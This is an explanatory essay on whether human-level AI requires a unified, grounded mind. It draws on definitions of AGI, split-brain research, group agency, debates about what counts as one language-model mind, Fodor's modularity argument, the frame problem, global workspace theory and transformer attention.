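# Does Human-Level AI Need a Unified Mind That Understands What Things Mean?

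## Narrow AI, general AI and the argument for a unified mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s as an attempt to build machines that could think about anything. For most of its history, however, it produced specialised programs that did things like play chess, recognise speech or translate. People have long disagreed about whether enough of these programs together could be as capable as a person. Some argue that they never could, because general intelligence needs a single mind that understands what its words and symbols are about. This argument combines separate claims about ability, design and meaning, and people who accept one often reject another.

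### Narrow and general

A narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. AlphaGo combines neural networks (webs of simple arithmetic units whose connections change during training) with search. The networks pick out promising moves and estimate who is winning, and the search plays out continuations before the program chooses a move. Its 37th move in the second game startled expert commentators, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee calling it "really creative and beautiful".

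Still, AlphaGo does not understand what a stone or a board is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis chose it as their example of narrowness for this reason. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (Davis and Marcus, 2021) adds that engineers would have to retrain it from scratch to play on a rectangular board instead of a square one. The program receives the position as a grid of numbers and outputs a point on that grid, and its training included nothing about slate, wood or the person across the table.

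General intelligence is competence across an open-ended range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Much of the literature calls an AI with this property artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, not knowing that an earlier writer, Gubrud, had got there first. Legg and Marcus Hutter later gave the idea a mathematical form. Take every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward that a system π can expect to earn there, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The intelligence of π is then

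Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

summed over all those environments, so that simple ones count for more. No computer can work out the sum exactly, but it makes the idea of generality precise, and it contains no term for how π works inside.

Other definitions emphasize learning. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has spent decades designing a general reasoning system, measures intelligence only by what a system can learn to do, not by what it can already do (Wang, 2006, in *Artificial Intelligence*). He argues that once the test problems are fixed, someone can always design a program that handles those problems and nothing else.

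Generality also comes in degrees. A 2023 Google DeepMind framework by Morris and colleagues has two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel find this split too coarse and propose five levels.

Human-level AI is AI that can do the range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do, but definitions differ on which people it must match. Genewein and colleagues compare it with the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes a definition common in expert surveys, under which the system must be able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, whose definition is collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), require it to beat the smartest humans at every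 cognitive skill. Two people who agree on what a machine can do may therefore disagree about whether it is human-level AI.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best people and human organisations in nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not qualify because they exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain.

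An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Human-level AI need not be an agent, at least in theory. Genewein and colleagues describe "oracles", which answer questions, possibly at a superhuman level, without pursuing goals of their own. They concede that an oracle in regular contact with the world is a limited agent, because its answers are actions.

### How a language model learns

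A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Engineers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Repeated over the whole body of text, this reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), which is higher when the network assigns lower probabilities to the actual tokens. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, using examples of instructions followed well, people's ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The finished model can perform a new task from a few examples in the user's request, and it often does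 better if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

The training task is as narrow as AlphaGo's, but the resulting abilities are broad. Translation, summarising and judging the mood of a review were once separate research fields, each with its own systems. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes how a single trained model came to outdo the specialist systems at all of them. Some abilities appear without anyone having aimed for them. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. How sudden such jumps are depends partly on how the test is scored. By late 2026 Genewein and colleagues could list AI runs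 that had constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They still judge current models not general enough to count as human-level AI.

Language models therefore don't fit neatly into either the narrow or the general category. They can answer questions about what a Go stone is and how play might change on a rectangular board, which AlphaGo could not do. Much of the argument depends on whether a language model has any understanding of what a stone is, or can only produce the kinds of sentences people write about stones.

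### The argument

The argument for a unified mind has four premises.

1. Performing at human level over an open range of tasks requires one unified cognitive system.
2. Such a system must understand what things mean.
3. Understanding requires grounding.
4. Collections of narrow systems, and language models, lack unity or grounding.

Therefore neither can become human-level AI, and neither can become superintelligence, which asks for more.

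Understanding here means grasping how the parts of a subject connect, well enough to explain, predict and handle new cases. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they are about, so that the symbols have meaning for the system itself.

The argument is missing a premise. Premise 4 describes what these systems lack, while the conclusion is about what they can become. A defender has to add that the lack is permanent, and that no further training, camera, robot arm or better connection between the parts would fix it. The "or" in premise 4 also means that there are two arguments here, one based on unity alone and the other on grounding. The grounding argument can still hold even if unity turns out not to matter, provided that human-level work requires understanding from whatever does the work.

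Wang gives the clearest defence of the demand for unity. He calls intelligence "a unified mechanism" but accepts specialised tools as long as a general system controls them. He compares this system to a pair of hands, which no collection of machines can replace, even though a machine can be built to do any given job better. He thinks an intelligent core should choose a tool, run it, check the result, and find a way to manage without one when no tool fits. Without such a core, he argues, specialised systems work badly together because their designers built them on different assumptions, which makes it hard to pass data between them consistently, even though passing the data is easy. He also suspects that the whole may be simpler to make than a part, just as people can grow a tree but cannot produce a leaf alone.

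This supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Wang writes that mixed collections are "not the best way to achieve AI", which is advice to engineers, whereas premise 1 is a claim about what is possible. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, find that nearly all researchers in the field treat intelligence as a whole, as Wang does. They doubt that this is wise, because if human general intelligence arises from several distinct processes that interact as a person develops, a single general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong thing to build. Davis and Marcus argue more bluntly that the mind is "not one thing, but many", and that any theory that reduces intelligence to one principle will fail.

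Yet Davis and Marcus firmly accept premise 2, the demand for understanding. A preschooler who sees a photograph of an iguana for the first time can recognise a live one soon afterwards. The child can also work out that iguanas eat, breathe, start small, grow and die, because the child already has a rough theory of animals. Davis and Marcus argue that a general intelligence will need theories of the same kind. Krakauer and colleagues link intelligence and understanding even more closely, calling intelligence "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability". *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) opposes this view and describes general intelligence as an archipelago of experts.

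The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss made an early case for premise 3, the demand for grounding. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, holds that concepts get their meaning from features that a system senses directly in the world. Systems that do not form their concepts through interactive perception "lack crucial meaning", and he counts this among the limitations that will together "cripple any aspiring AGI". John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read, raises a related worry. Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that an agent whose symbols are not connected to the shared world could not serve as a witness or enter into a contract. That shows why courts and markets want grounded agents, but it does not yet show that an ungrounded one would do the work badly.

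Premise 4 is about actual machines, so it can become outdated as they change. When Davis and Marcus wrote, they could cite a language model that couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. That example doesn't count against the models of 2026. In *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) saw no clear path to general intelligence in either ChatGPT or AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Voss runs a company that sells a rival approach, and the judgement predates the feats that Genewein and colleagues list.

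A more durable version appears in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). It grants that models have rich internal representations (states that stand for something and that the network uses accordingly) and can transfer abilities between domains, but denies that they have human-like understanding or "unified beliefs or intentions". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds such denials premature and objects that critics often treat understanding as all or nothing. Shojaee and colleagues, for instance, concluded in 2025 that "reasoning" models do not think, because the models failed on scaled-up logic puzzles. That conclusion follows only if any shortfall from human performance means the ability is absent, but humans also differ from one another in these abilities.

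None of these writers makes the whole argument. Voss comes nearest, since he wanted both knowledge held in a single integrated network and concepts grounded in perception. But, writing long before ChatGPT, he concluded that engineers could build general intelligence with the hardware and software of 2002. Bakshi concludes that neither scaling up current models nor any single advance in architecture can produce general intelligence, which is closer to the argument's conclusion. But grounding is only one of the 23 constraints Bakshi lists as an alternative to theories with one missing ingredient, and some of the others lie outside any individual mind, in institutions and incentives.

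### Performance, organisation and mind

The premises connect three questions that one can answer separately: what a system can do; whether it is organised as one integrated whole, a core with tools or a crowd of separate parts; and whether it has a mind, in the sense that anything means something to it, or that it believes or feels anything. Premise 1 moves from performance to organisation, and premises 2 and 3 move from organisation to mind, or at least to meaning. The reverse inference, from a unified mind to human-level performance, fails because a dog has one brain and presumably feels things, but cannot do accounting.

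In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He leaves open whether it runs on one computer, a network of them or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. But he excludes companies and the scientific community, partly because they do many things worse than a single brain (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community) and partly because "they are not intellects". The second reason concerns how a system is organised, which the definition otherwise leaves open. Genewein and colleagues drop this requirement, because a superintelligence in their sense may be a collective of millions of instances. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues go further and consider only what a system can do, whatever the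 process behind it.

Other combinations are just as possible. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts the argument's claim about grounding without its claim about unity. It agrees that language models lack the perceptual grounding of human thought, but looks for general intelligence in societies of specialised modules, each handling one kind of task. Kyambadde's doctoral thesis ties performance to mind. It argues that qualitative states, the felt side of experience, let a thinking thing get meaning from the world for itself, and that a machine with human-like general intelligence would need something that plays the same role.

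The questions are easiest to confuse when they are put in terms of "understanding". *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from a human-like kind that involves a body and experience. Premise 2 is plausible if it refers to functional understanding, because human-level work includes handling new cases. But then good performance on new cases is itself evidence of understanding, so a critic of language models has to examine how they perform. If premise 2 refers to the experiential kind, performance may be no evidence at all, and the premise needs a separate argument for why the quality of the work should depend on what, if anything, the worker feels.

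The word "unified" is nearly as vague. Current products surround a language model with tools, retrieval and external memory. This looks much like Wang's core with its plugged-in tools, although Wang also wanted the core to keep learning from its own experience. Whether such a system lacks unity depends on what would make it one system.

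## What it could mean for a system to be one mind

Descartes thought the unity of his own mind was obvious. He could find no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and since anything material has parts, he concluded that the mind is not material. Later philosophers have used the word "unity" for many other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) lists ten senses, and there are more. The four that matter for the argument about AI concern what the parts of a system know, how the parts work, what they aim at, and whether there is anyone there to experience anything.

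### Four senses of unity

A system has shared information when information in any one part can guide what any other part does. This is the extreme case of integration, and most systems fall short of it because information moves between their parts slowly, in summary, or only on request. The Stanford Encyclopedia's term for the conscious version is "access unity." For example, a driver can report both what she sees and what she hears, and can reason from the two together.

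A system has common principles when it uses the same few ideas or mechanisms in many domains. One way to make this exact is to use program length, which Legg and Hutter used in their measure of intelligence. The shortest description of how the system handles all its domains should be much shorter than the total length of separate descriptions for each domain. Newton's laws unify falling apples and orbiting moons in this way. The parts of a system can share principles without communicating, as two pocket calculators in different countries do.

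A system has one set of goals when its actions all serve a single consistent ranking of outcomes. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one ranks higher or the two rank equally. It must also be transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. When results are uncertain, the ranking must also cover gambles.

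A system is one subject when everything it experiences belongs to a single point of view. At any moment, there is something it is like to have all its experiences together, not just to have each one. Over time, it remains the same self. Some philosophers also use a thinner notion of a lasting self, made up of connected memories, beliefs and aims. A machine that feels nothing could have a self in this sense.

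Even in everyday cases, a group can have one of these kinds of unity without another. Two chess players share all the information on the board but want opposite results. The cells of a spy ring work for one goal but know as little as possible about each other. So premise 1, that human-level work requires one unified system, could mean that the system has to pool its knowledge, run on a few general principles, have consistent goals, or be someone.

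### Divided brains

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it as a last resort against severe epilepsy, to stop seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of space and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga, at Caltech, used this layout to give information to one hemisphere at a time.

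An essay from Closer to Truth describes one of Sperry's experiments, in which a patient saw the word "key" on her left and "ring" on her right. She said she saw "ring" and denied seeing any other word. When asked to pick out the object with her left hand, she chose a key, although a ring and a keyring were also available. She then said she had picked a ring.

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged, which makes it harder to conclude that the surgery left them with two minds, only one of which could talk. *Split brain* (2017), by Yair Pinto's team at the University of Amsterdam, challenged the classic laboratory finding itself. In five experiments, two patients had to detect, locate, match or name dots, shapes and pictures on either side of a screen, while an eye-tracker checked that they were looking at the centre. The experimenters varied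 whether the patients answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech.

The patients could not compare two things on opposite sides, and their accuracy often depended on which side a picture appeared. But how they answered made no difference. Whether they spoke or used the right hand, they responded to things on the left with accuracy well above chance, including on trials where they felt confident. The team concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

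Gazzaniga and three colleagues disagreed in *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), arguing that the hemispheres may have been passing each other hints, perhaps through tiny movements of the eyes or face. One earlier patient could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed to his mute hemisphere, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Another patient, shown "hot" and "dog" on opposite sides, drew a fire with a dog on top, never a hot dog.

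The two camps also differ over what the 2017 experiments found. *Split brain* reports that patients recognised both what a stimulus was and where it was, whichever way they answered. Volz and colleagues say that only the stimulus's location crossed between the hemispheres. Members of both camps wrote a review together, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). It treats as established that patients can detect and locate stimuli across the whole visual field, and is more cautious about anything beyond that.

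The best evidence for two streams of experience may be a task that the patients do better than other people. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients searched an array of shapes about twice as fast when half of it went to each hemisphere, while ordinary volunteers gained nothing from the division. Pinto's side replies that other experiments have found such gains in healthy people. Even if the patients' advantage is real, it shows two searches running at once, which need not require two minds. The advantage would still count against any general rule that less sharing worsens performance.

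In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) asked a patient, DDC, to judge whether two briefly shown shapes were the same. With one shape on each side he did no better than guessing, yet he was highly confident on 52 per cent of those trials, against 21 per cent when both shapes were on one side. He felt that he saw a whole scene, but could not put its halves together. In a second experiment he saw a shape, and then a symbol telling him whether to report it. He could combine the two across hemispheres when the task made him do it deliberately, one step at a time.

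Nobody disputes that the surgery disrupts the sharing of information between the hemispheres. It is still unclear whether the surgery creates two subjects, and de Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence cannot settle the question. They suggest asking each hemisphere to choose freely among four options by imagining something, and reading both choices from brain scans. If the choices were unrelated, it would be hard to argue that the patient has a single mind. There may not be a whole number of subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view on which a patient's fear could be unified with seeing "tax" and with seeing "able", though the two experiences are not unified with each other.

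One split-brain patient's case suggests that the parts of a system can share information widely without a direct connection between every pair of them. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely with one who had kept about a centimetre at the back. The researchers touched a finger on one hand and asked for the matching spot on the other, or put a spoon in the left hand and asked for its name. The first three patients showed the classic deficits. The fourth showed none, although the researchers had expected him to manage only with vision. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that scans also showed coordinated activity between his hemispheres, and that the team suspects his brain had rerouted communication between them in the six years since surgery.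 He is only one patient, and the tests measured behaviour, not experience.

### Colonies and firms

An ant colony works with much less sharing. Foragers lay scent on the way back from food, and other ants follow the stronger trail. Ants finish a shorter route sooner, so scent builds up on it faster. The colony settles on that route even though no ant has compared it with the longer one. A few rules of this kind account for much of what a colony does.

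An ant colony can choose more consistently than its members. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found in 2011 that adding a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the original two, shifted the preferences of individual ants but not of whole colonies. A colony's unity of purpose is only rough, since workers in some species lay their own eggs and other workers eat them. If there is any experience in a colony, it more likely belongs to the individual ants than to the colony.

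Firms are a harder case, because people already speak of what a company believes and wants. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this talk can be literally true. They define an agent as anything that represents the world, has motivations, and acts on both together. A group can meet that standard, but not simply by adding up its members' opinions.

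Suppose a company will open a plant if and only if demand is strong and the site is safe. One director believes both. Another believes that demand is strong but the site is unsafe, and a third believes that the site is safe but demand is weak. Each condition wins by two votes to one, yet two of the three directors oppose opening the plant. If the company voted on each question separately, it would accept both conditions but reject opening the plant, which follows from them.

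List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem. No voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements. A firm that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of the other requirements. It might vote only on the conditions and let those votes settle the decision, but then it opens a plant that most of its directors oppose. This is why List and Pettit attribute the decision to the firm itself and not just to the people in it.

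A well-run firm can therefore come close to having one set of goals, even though its parts share information patchily and follow no common principles. Its payroll staff don't know what its laboratory staff know, and its lawyers and engineers work by different methods. List tentatively argued in 2018 that firms have no experience of their own. He drew on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a system integrates information. In a firm, information is far more integrated within each person's brain than between people. By the same reasoning, the theory predicts that a split brain has two conscious subjects.

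### What would count as one AI mind

A popular language model holds many conversations at once, and it is not obvious which of the things involved, if any, would be the mind. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning roughly that their behaviour can be interpreted as if they had beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's tests for identifying a quasi-agent. It must process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be coherent, have the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

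Chalmers settles on the thread as the best candidate, meaning the chain of running copies of a model that take over a conversation from one another. The model itself, meaning its design and trained parameters, does badly on these tests because it is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware also does badly, because one conversation may run on a server in New York and then on one in Texas, while each server handles many other people's conversations. A running copy, or "virtual instance", is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever machines. It is a better candidate than the model or the hardware, but some products switch models partway through a conversation, and only the thread includes the copies from before and after the switch.

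Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that none of these is a persisting mind. He argues that only the transcript and the model's parameters carry over from one step to the next, and that this connection is too weak. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. As a language model processes each token, it stores vectors at every layer and uses the relevant ones when processing later tokens. In the model Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

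Some of what passes along the links resembles an intention. When Anthropic's model Claude was asked to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated a representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the next line, and that representation steered the line towards that word. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to process the text afresh, without the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation passed between two models involves two minds, one after the other. If the conversation moves to another server running the same model, nearly the same internal states are rebuilt, so the case for a new mind is weaker.

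A running copy can also change character. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and made a change of about 15 per cent to the stored traces of that persona in its earlier replies. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. This was a small experiment on one model, but it poses a problem for Birch's view, because the transcript and the parameters were the same in both cases.

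Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates: the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, and the machinery behind a persona wherever that persona appears. The difficulty for both is that a new persona starts with access to everything the old one was thinking. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also favours the character, and treats the underlying model as an engine with no mind of its own. Beckmann and Butlin report Murray Shanahan's suggestion, in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six boundaries for an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with its surrounding software.

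Most of these proposals concern the thinner kind of self. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers attends to the mechanics of conversations and leaves out experience. The objection is fair if the question is who feels something, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's mechanics as an account of how information and aims hold together.

When one model has a thousand users, its conversations share everything it learned in training, but nothing a user says in one reaches the others unless the product adds a memory. All the conversations run on the same network, though this doesn't settle whether that network works by a few principles or by thousands of separate tricks. In practice, the conversations don't serve one set of goals either, since the model will help two users who are suing each other.

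A team of copies working on one project is closer to a firm than to a single mind. The copies have a common task and can send each other text messages, but they don't share the internal states behind those messages. Each copy therefore shares less with the others than it does with its own past. Being exactly alike does not make them one subject either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern, much as two copies of a novel are the same book but can be damaged separately.

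| Case | Shared information | Common principles | One set of goals | One subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-brain patient | Partly | As before surgery | Mostly | Disputed |
| Ant colony | Very little | Largely | Roughly | Probably not |
| Firm | Partly | No | If well run | Probably not |
| One model, many conversations | From training only | Same network; inner workings open | No | Disputed |
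| Team of copies | Through messages | Same network; inner workings open | If given one task | Probably not |

Writers who demand unity often want different things, which correspond to different columns of this table. Voss's call for a single integrated network is a demand for shared information, and Wang's "unified mechanism" is mainly a demand for common principles. The complaint about intentions in *Six misconceptions about large language models* is closest to a complaint about goals. Bostrom's remark that companies "are not intellects" can't be about experience, since his definition leaves open the question of consciousness. Evidence for one of these demands may not support the others. If patchwork AGI failed because its agents could not pool their information, that would support Voss, but it would not show that AGI needs a subject that experiences the work.

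## Whether general intelligence needs everything it knows in one place

The strongest argument for pooling information comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, he accepted that part of the mind consists of modules, which each handle one kind of input and have little access to what the rest of the mind knows. Vision is the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, because your visual system can't use what you learned. Fodor argued that belief does not work this way. If he was right, a general intelligence can't consist only of modules.

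### Fodor's argument

To find out whether a restaurant will be open tonight, you would normally check its opening hours, but it could also matter that the owner's daughter is getting married or that a water main has burst in the next street. Nobody could list beforehand everything that might matter, and Fodor concluded that anything a person knows may be relevant to anything else.

He added that people judge a belief by how well it fits with all their others. If the restaurant's windows are dark, it may have closed for the night, or the staff may be hiding from you. Both would explain the darkness, but believing the second would force you to revise many of your other beliefs. How many depends on your beliefs as a whole, so you can't find out by looking at only a few of them.

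A module can do neither of these things. If a restaurant module stores only opening hours, the burst water main cannot change its answer. Adding a module that knows about water mains won't help unless something brings the two facts together. According to Dietrich and Fields, Fodor's thesis is that the mind has closed-off modules and a central processor that is not closed off.

In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that this makes thinking sound too much like science. Scientists can weigh a theory against everything known because they have books, colleagues and sometimes centuries. A person making up her mind has seconds or minutes, and often nothing to write on. This is a good reason to doubt that people test each belief against all their others. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the argument, because someone with only a few seconds may still remember the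 water main. Any piece of knowledge has to be available, even though most of it goes unused each time.

Carruthers and Dan Sperber go further and hold that the whole mind, including central thought, is modular. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, later theorists of modularity often define modules less strictly than Fodor did. If their modules can receive information from most other modules, those modules are not the kind Fodor was arguing against.

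Fodor could not see how any mechanism could pick out what matters from everything a person knows. He therefore expected central thought to remain mysterious for the foreseeable future, and he did not think he had described how to build an intelligent machine.

### The frame problem

Suppose a household robot carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. It has to update its record of where the cup is, and also know that the cup is still blue and the sofa is still in the living room. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. They were working in formal logic, where conclusions follow only from what has been stated. A robot with 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the house could need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all of them to specify that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact.

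Logicians found the workable shortcut of assuming that things stay as they are unless something is known to change them. Working out what does change is harder. When the robot carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen to the desk, the coffee moves too, a spill could now damage the laptop on the desk, and anyone looking for the cup in the kitchen won't find it. The robot has to notice these consequences without checking everything it knows, because checking a million facts at a millisecond each would take 17 minutes. Often a consequence depends on a pair of facts, such as a wobbly desk and an open laptop. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly 16 years to check.

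Exceptions cause similar trouble. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, Cassimatis gives the example of a hill symbol on a map, which means there is a hill at that spot unless developers have levelled it or the map shows shifting sand dunes. But the symbol is still reliable if the dunes are part of a protected historical site or the map comes from constantly updated satellite images. People recognise these exceptions almost at once, even though nobody learns them all in advance.

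On its own, putting everything a system knows in one place makes Fodor's problem of picking out relevant information worse, because there is more to sort through. AlphaGo doesn't face this problem because nothing off the board affects the game, but a general system needs a good way of selecting information as well as wide access to it.

People don't always select the knowledge that is relevant, as when they drive off with their coffee on the roof of the car. Dietrich and Fields argue that Fodor's thesis commits him to an ideal of rationality and is incompatible with explaining the mind as a computer. Human-level AI doesn't have to meet that ideal, since it can overlook about as much as people do.

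### Combining different kinds of reasoning

A system must also be able to use the relevant facts together once it has found them, a challenge Cassimatis calls the integration problem. People combine logic, probability and memories of similar cases. If a friend has not arrived at the station, you might reason that she must be on the next train, estimate how often that train is late, and remember that she once slept through her stop. But the best computer models of each kind of reasoning work in very different ways.

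Important information can be lost when separate programs pass answers to each other. Suppose a statistical module finds that a claim is 80 per cent likely, and a logic module that cannot represent probabilities records it as true. If a conclusion requires ten such claims to be true, the logic module will treat it as certain, even though the chance that all ten are true is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) if they are independent.

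In *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), Thórisson and Nivel argue that abilities such as attention, learning and a sense of time cannot be separate components, because everything else depends on them. A household robot should be able to do the laundry and play with the cat, but it must also react if the cat jumps into the washing machine. A module that attends only to laundry would not notice the cat and would start the wash.

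Some researchers predicted that engineers who joined hand-made modules together would soon find the connections too complex to manage. Language models, the most general AI systems so far, came from training large networks instead, which fits the prediction. But modules that are hard to join by hand might still be able to learn to work together.

### Newell, Baars and Minsky

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wanted a single architecture for all of thought, and he built one called Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar kept its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, and a description of the current situation in a working memory. Every rule whose "if" part matched the situation took effect, whatever its subject, and together the rules proposed what to do next. If they proposed nothing, or their proposals conflicted, Soar made resolving the impasse a new goal and worked on it with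 the same rules. It then stored the solution as another rule so that the impasse would not recur.

Soar's rules share one working memory, so any rule can potentially apply to any problem. But a rule about spilled coffee applies only if its conditions match something in working memory, so Soar finds relevant knowledge only where a programmer has already written the connection or Soar has learned it by resolving an earlier impasse. Later versions added separate memories for facts and past events, and a system for mental imagery. They kept the shared working memory but no longer stored all long-term knowledge in one format.

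The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Fast, specialized circuits for vision, language and movement work in parallel and largely independently. Their results compete for a workspace with very limited capacity, which broadcasts the winning result to all the circuits. A sudden, widespread burst of brain activity marks a result's entry into the workspace, about a quarter of a second after a person sees or hears something.

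Global workspace theory is best known as an account of consciousness, but Baars and Murray Shanahan argued in 2005 that it also helps with the frame problem, because no central processor has to search everything the system knows. If the workspace broadcasts the fact that coffee is next to a laptop, specialized processes can all check it against their own knowledge at the same time, and one that handles liquids and electronics can respond. But the responses then have to compete for the workspace, so the system still needs a way to rank a warning about the laptop above a reminder about lunch.

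A workspace also saves wiring. Linking n modules directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 1,225 for 50 modules, whereas a workspace needs only 50, one per module. Adding a 51st module takes 50 new links with direct wiring and one with a workspace. The disadvantage is congestion. With direct links, 25 pairs of modules could exchange messages at once, but if the workspace carries one message at a time, other messages have to wait.

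Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as made up of many simple agents, none of them intelligent. An agent that builds towers from toy blocks relies on one that adds a block, which relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Each agent deals with only a few others. Minsky thought intelligence comes from the variety of these agents and the ways they work together, and that it does not need any single principle.

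Even so, Minsky's theory includes a kind of broadcast. Thinking of an apple has to activate agents for colour, shape and taste, which have no common language. He proposed a signal, the polyneme, that goes to many groups of agents at once, and each group learns its own response to it. Of the four senses of unity, he rejected common principles and a single subject, but his agents still need to share information.

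### How a transformer shares information

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, which at first records little more than which token it is. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own result to it:

x ← x + f(x),

where x is the vector and f(x) is what the layer computes from it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe this running state as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns it into a score for each possible next token.

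Attention moves information between tokens. At position i the model computes a query qᵢ, which is roughly what it would be useful to know there. Each position j up to and including i has a key kⱼ, which indicates what it has to offer, and a value vⱼ, which is the information itself. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that position gets:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The model then adds up the values in proportion to their weights. In "Maya put her coffee beside the laptop and it spilled", this lets the state at "spilled" draw mostly on "coffee".

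With full attention, therefore, no earlier part of the text is closed off the way Fodor's modules are. Full attention also handles relevance by something close to brute force. A million tokens make about 500 billion pairs, enough to keep the robot busy for 16 years, but a transformer with full attention scores every pair many times over, on chips that do much of the arithmetic in parallel.

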